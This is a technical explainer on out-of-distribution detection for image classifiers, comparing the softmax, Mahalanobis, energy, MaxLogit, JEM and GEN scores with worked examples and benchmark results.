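# Energy-based scores for out-of-distribution detection: fixed formulas versus learned and parametric scores

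## How a classifier's inputs are scored for familiarity

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A network trained to sort pictures into ten classes can output only those classes, so it labels a photograph of a mushroom as, say, a frog or a truck, sometimes with high probability. A detector runs alongside the classifier to flag such inputs before anyone acts on the label. Researchers call inputs from the training distribution in-distribution (ID) and all others out-of-distribution (OOD).

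*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) compares out-of-distribution detection with three related tasks. In anomaly detection, the training data may already contain some abnormal examples. In novelty detection, there is a single normal class. In open-set recognition, the test data include classes held back from the same dataset. The methods overlap so much that researchers often use the names interchangeably.

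Almost every detector consists of a score and a threshold. The score s(x) is a number computed for the input x, and here a higher score means a more familiar input. The detector accepts x if s(x) is at least the threshold τ and flags it otherwise. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe this as a hypothesis test on a single sample, with the null hypothesis that x came from the training distribution. The alternative is that x came from anywhere else, and nobody can collect a fair sample of all those possibilities, so the threshold is usually set on in-distribution (ID) data alone. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, choose it so that a high fraction of ID inputs pass, and the customary figure is 95%. This choice fixes how often the detector rejects a familiar input, but how many unfamiliar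 inputs it accepts depends on the score.

An input can look unfamiliar because it belongs to a new class or because it shows a known class in a new form, such as a blurred photo of a dog. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts the blurred dog as in-distribution, since a good classifier should still recognise it. Here, too, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) only if it belongs to none of the classifier's classes.

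### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor guide when ID inputs far outnumber OOD ones, because a detector that accepts everything will still have high accuracy. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) raised this problem when they set out the task in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. The field relies mainly on FPR95 and AUROC instead, and a small invented example is enough to compute both. Suppose 20 ID inputs receive the scores 0.30, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63, 0.66, 0.70, 0.72, 0.75, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86, 0.88, 0.90, 0.91, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and five OOD inputs receive the scores below.

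| OOD input | Score | Accepted at τ = 0.52? | ID inputs with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | no | 20 |
| B | 0.40 | no | 19 |
| C | 0.55 | yes | 18 |
| D | 0.65 | yes | 16 |
| E | 0.81 | yes | 10 |

Accepting 95% of the ID inputs (19 of 20) requires a threshold of 0.52. Three of the five OOD inputs also pass, so the false positive rate at 95% acceptance (FPR95), where lower is better, is 60%. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The last column counts the correctly ordered pairs, which total 83 out of 20 × 5 = 100, so the AUROC is 83%. Random scoring would give 50%.

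The same change in scores can affect FPR95 and AUROC by different amounts. If the ID score of 0.52 rises to 0.60, the threshold rises to 0.58, which excludes input C. FPR95 then falls from 60% to 40%, while AUROC rises only from 83% to 84%. FPR95 changes more because it is sensitive to the few ID inputs with the lowest scores, whereas AUROC averages over the whole ranking.

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so taking logarithms or adding the same constant to every score changes neither. This means a density can be used as a score even when its normalising constant can't be computed. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class and a high score as a sign of it, the reverse of the convention here. This reversal doesn't affect AUROC, but it can change FPR95, because a false positive becomes an ID input wrongly flagged as OOD. FPR95 figures from two papers are therefore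 comparable only if both treat the same class as positive.

### The standard test beds

The three most common training sets are CIFAR-10, with 50,000 small colour images in ten classes; CIFAR-100, with the same number in 100 classes; and ImageNet-1k, with about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. OpenOOD, the benchmark framework of Zhang and colleagues, pairs each with fixed near-OOD test sets, which resemble the training classes, and far-OOD test sets, which plainly differ from them.

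| Training data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST and SVHN (digits), Textures, Places365 (scenes) |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | the same four |
| ImageNet-1k | SSB-hard, NINCO (both of objects outside the 1,000 classes) | iNaturalist (plants and animals), Textures, OpenImage-O |

The framework also sets aside separate OOD images for choosing constants, so that scores don't have to be tuned on the test images, as they were in earlier papers.

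These test beds have two weaknesses that affect any comparison. First, Zhang and colleagues found no clean way to separate near from far by meaning with 1,000 varied classes, so for ImageNet they grouped the datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. "Near-OOD" there partly means "hard". Second, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports that 655 of the 50,000 images in the ImageNet-1k validation set, which is used as ID data, belong to none of the 1,000 classes. The standard evaluation penalizes a detector for correctly flagging one of them. These images are very hard to detect when used as an OOD test set, and no combination of classifier and detector in the study had an FPR95 below 51%.

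### The softmax score

The simplest score comes free with the classifier. The last layer of the network produces one number per class, the logits f_1(x), …, f_K(x), and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one. The softmax score, also called maximum softmax probability or MSP, is the largest of these:

s(x) = max_c exp(f_c(x)) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the top class probability as a baseline score and found that it worked well. With scene photographs as OOD inputs, the AUROC was 95% for a CIFAR-10 network and 91% for a CIFAR-100 network. They distinguished the score's ranking of inputs from the probability itself. A network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, which is far too high to be taken as confidence. The AUROC on the same noise was still 90%, because real digits usually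 scored even higher. AUROCs are lower on OpenOOD's test sets. On ImageNet-1k with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, Zhang and colleagues report 76.0% for near-OOD and 85.2% for far-OOD.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to distrust a classifier's confidence on inputs far from its training data. A ReLU network alternates linear layers with a function that replaces negative values by zero. This divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there, because there are only finitely many. From that point each logit is a straight line in α, and the logit with the largest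 slope exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit.

For example, if the logits of two classes are 0.3α and 0.1α, the gap between them is 0.2α, so the top probability is 55% at α = 1, 88% at α = 10 and above 99.99% at α = 50. According to the theorem, the top probability tends to one for almost every starting input. Dividing all logits by a constant, the temperature, makes the lines shallower, so the top probability still tends to one, but more slowly.

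Pixel values are bounded, so real images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply to them directly. Their measurements on real images are more practical evidence. A network trained on CIFAR-10 gave an average top probability of 0.95 to CIFAR-10 test images and 0.80 to SVHN's pictures of house numbers, with an FPR95 of 78%.

The softmax score can also fail on inputs that are not far from the training data. It measures doubt about which known class is right, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is a different quantity from unfamiliarity. An ImageNet photograph that contains several objects is in-distribution (ID) but still produces doubt. Pictures of striped textures are out-of-distribution but produce no more doubt than ordinary ID images,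 so the score detects them at close to chance. Across 14 ImageNet models, the average FPR95 of scores computed from the logits was above 60%. These included the energy score, which summarizes the same logits in a different way.

### Density and the Mahalanobis score

Softmax probabilities estimate how likely each class is given an input x, but they do not directly measure how common inputs like x were in training. The density p(x) seems to be what a detector needs, because it is high where training data are plentiful and low where they are absent. Liu and colleagues call it a natural choice but note that densities estimated by deep generative models have proved unreliable for this purpose.

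Better estimation of p(x) would not remove every difficulty. Li and colleagues point out that the probability that x is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and p(x) is only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, ID data follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD data follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. Scoring by the true ID density flags points near 2, but also ID points near −2. A deliberately wrong model, centred far to the left, ranks points by how far left they lie and does better, with an AUROC of about 92.1% compared with 85.5% for the true density. However, choosing to centre the model on the left requires knowing where the OOD data are.

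*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) raises another problem, which is that a density score depends on the coordinates used to describe the inputs. Changing coordinates rescales the density at each point according to how much the space is stretched there, so two inputs can swap ranks even though neither has changed. Detectors mostly use the network's features as coordinates. These features are the vector φ(x) produced by the layer just before the logits, where images of the same class tend to lie close together.

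The simplest density-like score in feature space is the Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. Run the training set through the network. Average the features of each class c to get a mean μ_c. Then compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how features scatter around their class means. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest mean, measured in units of that scatter:

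s(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Unlike ordinary distance, a distance that uses the matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the features vary less. Suppose features have variance 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another. A point two units from the mean along the first axis has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1. A point two units away along the second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16 and is far more unusual. If each class is Gaussian with covariance Σ, the score equals, up to a constant and a factor of two, the log density of x under its best-fitting class.

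Lee and colleagues justify modelling the features as Gaussian by a known result: if the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have the softmax form. The converse does not hold, because other feature distributions are also compatible with a softmax, and they claim only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As empirical support, they found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. For a CIFAR-10 network with SVHN as OOD data, the plain score had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for the softmax score. Their full method reached 3.6%, but it also perturbs the input and combines scores from several layers, using weights fitted by regression on validation samples.

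### Fixed, parametric and learned scores

The softmax score is a fixed score, meaning that it has no constants to choose once the classifier is given. A parametric score has one or a few constants that someone must choose. The standard example is dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax, which raised the far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1k from 85.2% to 87.6% in the OpenOOD results. A learned score has parameters, ranging from a handful of weights to a whole network, that are optimised on data during or after the classifier's training. Any score that leaves a trained classifier's weights unchanged is post-hoc, however much fitting it involves.

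Scores also differ in the data they need. The softmax score needs only the input itself. The Mahalanobis score needs ID training data, so someone who has downloaded only the network cannot compute it. It is a borderline fixed score because it has no constant to choose but requires estimating means and a covariance. Other methods need outlier data, which are real or synthetic examples that stand in for future OOD inputs. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, sort detectors by these requirements before comparing them, because a score is no use to someone who lacks the data it needs.

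One argument for fitting a score is that a fixed formula contains assumptions that may not hold for a particular network. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows how poorly they can fit. On the NINCO images, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of 31.3% with one vision transformer (ViT) and 58.2% with a SwinV2, a related design, even though the SwinV2 was the more accurate classifier. If the score's Gaussian assumption held, feature vectors of one class would all have nearly the same length. This is roughly true in the ViT, but in the SwinV2 the lengths vary widely and largely determine the score, so short vectors pass as familiar whether they come from ID or OOD images. Müller and Hein divided every feature vector by its length before scoring, which helped consistently across 44 models. Because this remedy is also a fixed formula, their results are stronger evidence that a wrong assumption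 does harm than that a score needs to be learned.

A closer fit to the training data does not reliably improve detection either. Using a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the estimated covariance in the Mahalanobis score's Gaussian model with the identity matrix. With each step, the model fit the ID features less well, but detection improved.

One objection to fitting a score is that it may learn the wrong thing. Lee and Kang trained a linear score on the features of CIFAR-100 networks, using ID images and images from OOD datasets. The AUROC was 94.5% on new images from an OOD dataset used in the fit, but 74.7% when they withheld that whole dataset, below the 80.8% of a formula with nothing fitted to OOD data. The linear score had learned to recognise particular datasets. A single constant chosen on OpenOOD's designated validation images showed no such loss, so the objection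 does not apply to every parametric score.

Fixed and learned scores also both depend on what the network's features contain. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The training did not require features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped in feature space, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. Where the overlap is complete, no function of those features can separate the two, whether it is fixed in advance or fitted to data.

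## The energy score: a fixed formula on the logits

The softmax score depends only on the gaps between a network's logits. Their overall level cancels when the softmax divides by the sum, so two inputs with very different logits can get the same score. The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses the same logits but keeps their overall level. It requires no training data and no change to the network. Liu and colleagues justified the score theoretically by arguing that it follows the probability density of the inputs. That argument is less well accepted than the score, and some of the objections come from papers co-written by Yixuan Li, one of the four people who proposed the score.

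### From logits to energy

In an energy-based model, a function assigns each input x a number E(x), the energy. The Gibbs distribution, which comes from statistical physics, converts energies into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Inputs with low energy have high density. The density of an input x is exp(−E(x)) divided by the partition function Z, which is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs. Dividing by Z makes the density integrate to one. Almost any function can serve as the energy, but nobody can compute Z for images, because the integral runs over every possible image.

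Liu and colleagues obtain an energy from an ordinary classifier. They begin with an input paired with a label y and define the energy of the pair as minus the logit, E(x, y) = −f_y(x). If the logit for "frog" is large, the picture and the label go well together and their energy is low. They then apply the Gibbs formula to the K possible labels of a single input:

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / Σ_k exp(−E(x, k)/T) = exp(f_y(x)/T) / Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

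With the temperature T set to 1, the right-hand side is the usual softmax, so the new description leaves the classifier's predictions exactly as they were. The denominator combines the evidence for all classes. Minus T times its logarithm is the free energy of the input, or simply its energy:

E(x) = −T log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)/T)

The detector uses the negative energy, s(x) = −E(x), as its score, so a higher score means a more familiar input. At T = 1 this score is the "log-sum-exp" of the logits, which is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials.

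The temperature T controls how much the smaller logits contribute. As T approaches zero, the score approaches the largest logit alone. When T is very large, the score is close to T log K plus the average logit. Because T log K is the same for every input, the detector in effect ranks inputs by their average logit. Liu and colleagues raised T from 1 to 1,000 on a CIFAR-10 network and found that FPR95 increased, so they set T = 1.

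### How energy relates to the softmax score

At T = 1, a short identity links the two scores. If f_max(x) is the largest logit, taking the logarithm of the softmax score gives

log(softmax score) = f_max(x) − log Σ_k exp(f_k(x)) = f_max(x) + E(x)

Familiar inputs tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy. This sum adds the two, so much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs cancels. Liu and colleagues conclude that the softmax score is a biased version of the energy score, computed after subtracting the largest logit from every logit.

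Three invented sets of logits for a three-class network show the effect.

| Logits | Softmax score | Energy | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | −10.00 | 10 |
| (5, −3, −4) | 0.9995 | −5.00 | 5 |
| (10, 10, 1) | 0.50 | −10.69 | 10 |

Every logit in the first row is 5 higher than in the second, so the softmax probabilities are the same but the energies differ by 5. Liu and colleagues report a similar pair from a real network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 test image had a softmax score of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while an SVHN house number had a softmax score of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

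The third row shows a less obvious property. Rearranging the identity gives

−E(x) = f_max(x) − log(softmax score)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the last term can only add to the energy score, and it adds most when the classifier is undecided. If two inputs have the same largest logit, the one whose label the classifier is less sure of gets the higher energy score. Li and colleagues group energy with the scores that measure uncertainty about the label, but that description fits the softmax score much better. For example, if the classifier gives an image similarly high logits for two dog breeds, the image looks unfamiliar by its softmax score but very familiar by its energy score.

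### MaxLogit

The amount that indecision can add has a limit. A sum of K exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times as large. Taking logarithms gives

f_max(x) ≤ −E(x) ≤ f_max(x) + log K

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) states the same bound for any temperature, with T log K in place of log K, and describes the energy score as a smooth approximation of the largest logit. At T = 1, the two can differ by at most 2.3 with 10 classes, 4.6 with 100 and 6.9 with 1,000. The difference reaches its maximum only when all the logits are equal, and it is negligible for confident predictions. In Liu and colleagues' pair of images, the identity gives a largest logit of about 7.1 for the house number, so the largest logit separates the two images as well as the energy does.

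The largest logit is itself an established score, MaxLogit. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (2019) because the softmax score works less well with many similar classes. ImageNet has groups of classes that look alike, and a classifier spreads its probability over them, so an ordinary ImageNet photograph can have a low softmax score just because its exact class is hard to determine. The largest logit does not fall when a similar class also has a large logit.

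Their results partly fit this motive. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are fairly distinct, average AUROC was practically the same for the softmax score (90.08%) and MaxLogit (90.22%). For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, with textures as OOD data, MaxLogit raised AUROC from 80% to 87% and cut FPR95 from 68% to 56%. The largest average gain, from 76.0% to 85.8% AUROC, was for a network trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365. However, much of that gain came from artificial images of blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scene types missing from the training data, AUROC rose only from 61% to 64%, and FPR95 worsened from 88% to 89%.

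Hendrycks and colleagues also tried the average logit, which the energy score reduces to at very high temperatures, on networks that assign several labels to one picture. On PASCAL VOC, one of the two datasets, the average logit had an FPR95 of 98.2%, compared with 35.6% for the largest logit. This result is consistent with Liu and colleagues' temperature experiment, although that experiment used a different kind of classifier.

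Later papers disagree about how useful the other logits are. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, call MaxLogit the simplest and most powerful method, then reduce its FPR95 on ImageNet-1k by 6.73% by adding some of the next-largest logits, choosing how many for each network. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticises MaxLogit for ignoring the other classes and finds that a softmax score with a temperature generally separates ID from OOD inputs better. Hendrycks and colleagues found the opposite, so keeping the size of the logits is not an advantage in every setting.

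### Does energy measure density?

Liu and colleagues describe energy scores as "provably aligned with the density of inputs". Their argument treats the energy above as the energy of a density over images, so that log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z. For a given network, log Z is the same for every input, so dropping it doesn't change the ranking of inputs. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) repeats this reasoning, and *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) gives the alignment with density as its reason for choosing the energy score.

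The algebra is right, but it concerns the density that the formula defines. It leaves open whether this density resembles that of the training data, and ordinary training does not force it to. A classifier learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for an input x with correct label y is

−log p(y | x) = −f_y(x) + log Σ_k exp(f_k(x))

Adding the same amount c(x) to every logit, where c can be any function of the input, lowers the first term by c(x) and raises the second by c(x), so the loss stays the same for every image. The class probabilities don't change either, but the energy score rises by c(x). Choosing c freely could therefore produce any ranking of inputs without changing a single prediction. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) pointed out this extra degree of freedom a year before the energy paper.

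Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a counterexample in which the data come from two equally common classes, each normally distributed with the same covariance. One set of logits that yields the correct class probabilities is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance to each class mean. Expanding the square gives a term that is the same for both classes, and dropping it makes the logits linear in x without changing the class probabilities.

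With one-dimensional data, class means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1, the first set of logits is −(x − 2)²/2 and −(x + 2)²/2. The second set is 2x − 2 and −2x − 2. The two sets differ by x²/2, which is c(x) in this example.

| x | Softmax score | Energy score, squared-distance logits | Energy score, linear logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (between the classes) | 0.50 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 2 (a class mean) | 0.9997 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
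| 6 (far from both classes) | 1.0000 | −8.00 | 10.00 |

With the squared-distance logits, the energy score equals the log density plus a constant, and x = 6 correctly comes last, but with the linear logits it comes first, well ahead of the class mean. No amount of labelled data would help in choosing the better set of logits, since both give a perfect classifier. The example matters in practice because the final layer of a neural network computes logits that are linear in the features.

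The same thing can happen far from the training data in a ReLU network. In the earlier example with logits of 0.3α and 0.1α, where α is the factor that scales the input, the energy score is 0.9 at α = 1, 3.1 at α = 10 and 15.0 at α = 50. The softmax score cannot exceed one, but the energy score keeps rising as long as the largest logit does, so it offers no general protection against the overconfidence Hein and colleagues described.

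In *ConjNorm*, a paper mainly about a different density score, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) give a condition the classes must meet for the energy score to track the data density. They treat the exponential of each logit as an unnormalised density for that class, with integral Φ(k), the partition function of class k. Each exponential must be divided by its own Φ(k) to become a proper class density, but the energy score adds the exponentials without dividing. If the classes are equally common, the score therefore tracks the overall density only if Φ(k) is the same for every class, which Peng and colleagues say may not hold in practice. If Φ were ten times as large for cats as for trucks, the energy score would overstate the density around cats tenfold relative to trucks. The formula with a single Z avoids the condition only by implying that cats are ten times as common as trucks, which is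 false for CIFAR-10.

Even if the partition functions were equal, energy would follow only the density that the logits define. In the two-class example, if x is limited to values between −10 and 10, the two linear logits have equal partition functions by symmetry, but the energy score ranks x = 6 above the class mean.

Guarrera and colleagues examined the CIFAR networks that Liu and colleagues had used and found that the typical size of the largest logit varied with the predicted class. They proposed a separate threshold for each class because a single threshold rejected ID images of some classes much more often than others. *TriScore* (2026) instead subtracts each logit's average over ID data before computing the energy. This removes a constant offset from each class but does not make the partition functions equal. It also makes the score depend on ID data as well as on the input.

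### Why familiar inputs often have larger logits

In reply to this objection, Liu and colleagues argue from the gradient of the loss that training favours some solutions over others with the same loss. In one training step, the logit of the correct class rises in proportion to 1 − p(y | x), and every other logit falls in proportion to its own class's probability. These changes sum to zero, so the average logit stays the same, but the energy score gives most weight to the largest logit, which usually moves.

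Suppose an image has class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first class is correct, the pushes on the logits are +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. Weighting each push by its class probability gives a sum of +0.16, so the energy score goes up. If the third class is correct, the pushes are −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9, and the weighted sum is −0.44, so the energy score goes down. Training therefore tends to raise the energy score of images that the network classifies correctly and lower it for those it gets wrong. This isn't guaranteed, because the logits in a real network share weights, so a step for one image also moves the logits of others.

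The gradient argument does not directly concern OOD inputs, but Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) provide evidence about them in *Open-Set Recognition*. They trained a small convolutional network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the length of its feature vectors for test images of all ten. The lengths were similar at the start but grew much more during training for the six known classes than for the four unseen ones. Longer feature vectors produce larger logits. Their explanation is that a network can reduce its loss by lengthening the features of easy images and shortening those of hard images, and that images of new classes resemble hard ones. The length of the feature vector alone also worked very well as a score.

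Vaze and colleagues adopted MaxLogit for this reason. With well-trained networks, it raised AUROC from 90.1% to 93.6% when some CIFAR-10 classes served as unknowns, and from 82.7% to 83.0% on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes. Longer training, stronger image augmentation and similar improvements to the classifier's training mattered far more on Tiny ImageNet, raising MaxLogit's AUROC from 69.6% to 83.0%.

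However, large logits are not a reliable sign of familiarity. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that the size of a CIFAR-10 network's logits kept growing during training for both ID images and SVHN images. Once the network classifies a training image correctly, scaling up all its logits still lowers the loss, so the logits keep growing without improving accuracy. They changed the loss so that it depends only on the direction of the logit vector. With networks trained this way, the plain softmax score had an average FPR95 of 15.7% on six OOD datasets, down from 49.5%. Removing logit size from the loss should not have helped this much if size were mainly a measure of familiarity. This method requires retraining, so it is no substitute for a post-hoc score.

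These findings make it plausible that energy will rank many unfamiliar inputs below familiar ones, at least when the unfamiliar inputs behave like difficult training images. But the findings do not connect the score to density. An image that strongly activates the network's features will have low energy even if such images are rare.

Morteza and Li proposed GEM, a score that replaces the logits in the energy formula with minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from the features to each class mean. If the features follow normal distributions with a shared covariance, GEM equals their log density up to a constant. This closer link to density did not make GEM consistently better at detection than the energy score. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was 57.0%, much better than the energy score's 73.6% and almost identical to the ordinary Mahalanobis score's. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 37.2%, worse than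 the energy score's 33.0%, although its AUROC was higher.

### Training the density reading: JEM

One way to tie energy to density is to train for it. Grathwohl and colleagues did so with the Joint Energy-based Model, or JEM. They use the logits to define a joint density of images and labels, p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z, and adding up over the labels gives the density of x whose energy is the one above. Its logarithm splits into two parts:

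log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first part is ordinary classifier training. The second part removes the freedom to add c(x) to the logits, because doing so now changes the likelihood of the image.

Maximising log p(x) without computing Z requires artificial images drawn from the model's own density. In each training step, JEM takes images from a stored pool, or occasionally random noise, and moves them 20 small steps towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time. It then updates the network to lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of the artificial ones. Once the two sets have indistinguishable energies, the updates cancel on average.

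This takes a lot of computation, and the training is unstable. Grathwohl and colleagues report that training regularly diverged, so they had to restart it with different settings. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.9%, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (Sustek, 2023) traces the instability to poor-quality artificial images, which unbalance the two halves of the update, and proposes a procedure that rebalances them. Researchers still use JEMs. For example, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses them as generative classifiers.

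JEM's density was a disappointing detector. The table combines results from Grathwohl and colleagues with Liu and colleagues' results for energy. All the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, but the two ordinary ones are different networks. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity face photographs.

| AUROC (%) | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, log density | 67 | 67 | 75 |
| JEM, softmax score | 89 | 87 | 79 |
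| Ordinary network, softmax score | 93 | 85 | 62 |
| Ordinary network, energy score | 91 | 87 | 78 |

JEM's density did far better on SVHN than that of Glow, a generative model with a computable density, which had an AUROC of 5%. But on all three datasets, JEM's softmax score and the energy score of an ordinary network both beat JEM's density.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Liu and colleagues was puzzled by that last result and asked why energy was so much more effective. JEM's log density is the energy score minus a constant, log Z, so the two should rank inputs identically for the same network. The difference must therefore come from the trained weights, and the network trained to model density was the worse detector. JEM's unstable training may have produced a poor density, or density may be the wrong score to use, as other evidence suggests. The table can't distinguish between these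 explanations. Either way, it is hard to attribute the energy score's success in 2020 to an alignment with density.

### The results of 2020

Liu and colleagues tested the score on a WideResNet, a convolutional network with wide layers, using six OOD datasets: Textures, SVHN, Places365, iSUN and two versions of LSUN, one with small crops and the other with shrunken images. iSUN and both versions of LSUN consist mostly of scenes. The results for CIFAR-10, which they also list by dataset in their supplement, were as follows.

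| OOD dataset | FPR95, softmax | FPR95, energy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28 | 52.79 | 88.50 | 85.22 |
| SVHN | 48.49 | 35.59 | 91.89 | 90.96 |
| Places365 | 59.48 | 40.14 | 88.20 | 89.89 |
| LSUN, cropped | 30.80 | 8.26 | 95.65 | 98.35 |
| LSUN, resized | 52.15 | 27.58 | 91.37 | 94.24 |
| iSUN | 56.03 | 33.68 | 89.83 | 92.62 |
| Average | 51.04 | 33.01 | 90.90 | 91.88 |

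The paper's headline figure is the 18-point fall in average FPR95. Average AUROC rose by only one point. On Textures and SVHN, AUROC fell even though FPR95 improved, so the energy score must have accepted more OOD images than the softmax score at some thresholds stricter than the 95% one. This is probably because the ID images near the 95% threshold are the ambiguous ones, whose ranking improves most under the energy score.

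On CIFAR-100, replacing the softmax score with the energy score lowered average FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60% and raised AUROC from 75.53% to 79.56%. Most of the drop in FPR95 came from the cropped LSUN images, where it fell from 66.54% to 35.32%. On the other five datasets it fell by about two points on average, and on SVHN the energy score was slightly worse than the softmax score.

The Mahalanobis score did much better on CIFAR-100, with an average FPR95 of 54.04%. (Liu and colleagues' code repository lists 54.64%, but the six results in the paper average 54.04%.) Its strengths were nearly the reverse of energy's, with an FPR95 of 21.23% on the resized LSUN images and 91.18% on the cropped ones. Because results vary so much between datasets, the average depends heavily on which six the researchers picked. The results also cover only small images and a single architecture. Li and colleagues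 note that the plain softmax score is still highly competitive on newer benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues stressed the energy score's lack of parameters as well as its accuracy. ODIN, an earlier method, divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters the input, so someone must choose the temperature and the size of the alteration. The full Mahalanobis method also requires tuning. Choosing such constants well requires examples of OOD inputs, and the energy score avoids the risk of tuning them on the wrong examples. It also did slightly better than ODIN, with an average FPR95 of 33.01% against 35.71% on CIFAR-10 and 73.60% against 74.64% on CIFAR-100. The same paper proposed fine-tuning the network on outlier data when they are available, which gives up the advantage of having nothing to tune.

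The formula contains a constant that has to be chosen, the temperature T. Liu and colleagues supported T = 1 by measuring FPR95 on OOD data for one CIFAR-10 network. They tested only temperatures of 1 and above, which leaves out the lower range where the score approaches MaxLogit as T falls toward 0.

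## GEN: an entropy of the softmax output with two constants

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. GEN, short for generalised entropy, rests on a different diagnosis: the softmax probabilities contain enough information for good detection, but the softmax score uses only the largest of them. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, proposed it partly for practical reasons. A company that sells access to a classifier may reveal its probabilities but keep its features and training data confidential. (The first author is Xixi Liu, not the Liu of the energy paper.)

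GEN sorts the class probabilities from largest to smallest, p_1 ≥ p_2 ≥ …, and computes

s(x) = −Σ_{j=1}^{M} p_j^γ (1 − p_j)^γ

GEN is a parametric score with two constants, an exponent γ between 0 and 1 and the number of classes in the sum, M. For ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, Liu, Lochman and Zach use γ = 0.1 and M = 100.

### What the two constants do

An entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread. The best-known version, Shannon entropy, is −Σ p_j log p_j. GEN replaces each term with p_j^γ(1 − p_j)^γ. Both entropies are zero for a one-hot prediction, which puts all the probability on one class. The usual classification losses push a network towards one-hot predictions on its training data, so inputs that resemble the training data should get nearly one-hot predictions. GEN is meant to detect small departures from one-hot predictions. The table shows how much a single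 class adds to each entropy.

| Probability of the class | Shannon | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.347 | 0.500 | 0.871 |
| 0.1 | 0.230 | 0.300 | 0.786 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | 0.099 | 0.630 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.501 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.398 |

With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a thousand adds more than half as much to the entropy as a class with a probability of one half, whereas in Shannon entropy it adds about 2% as much. A small γ therefore turns the entropy into something like a count of the classes with non-negligible probability.

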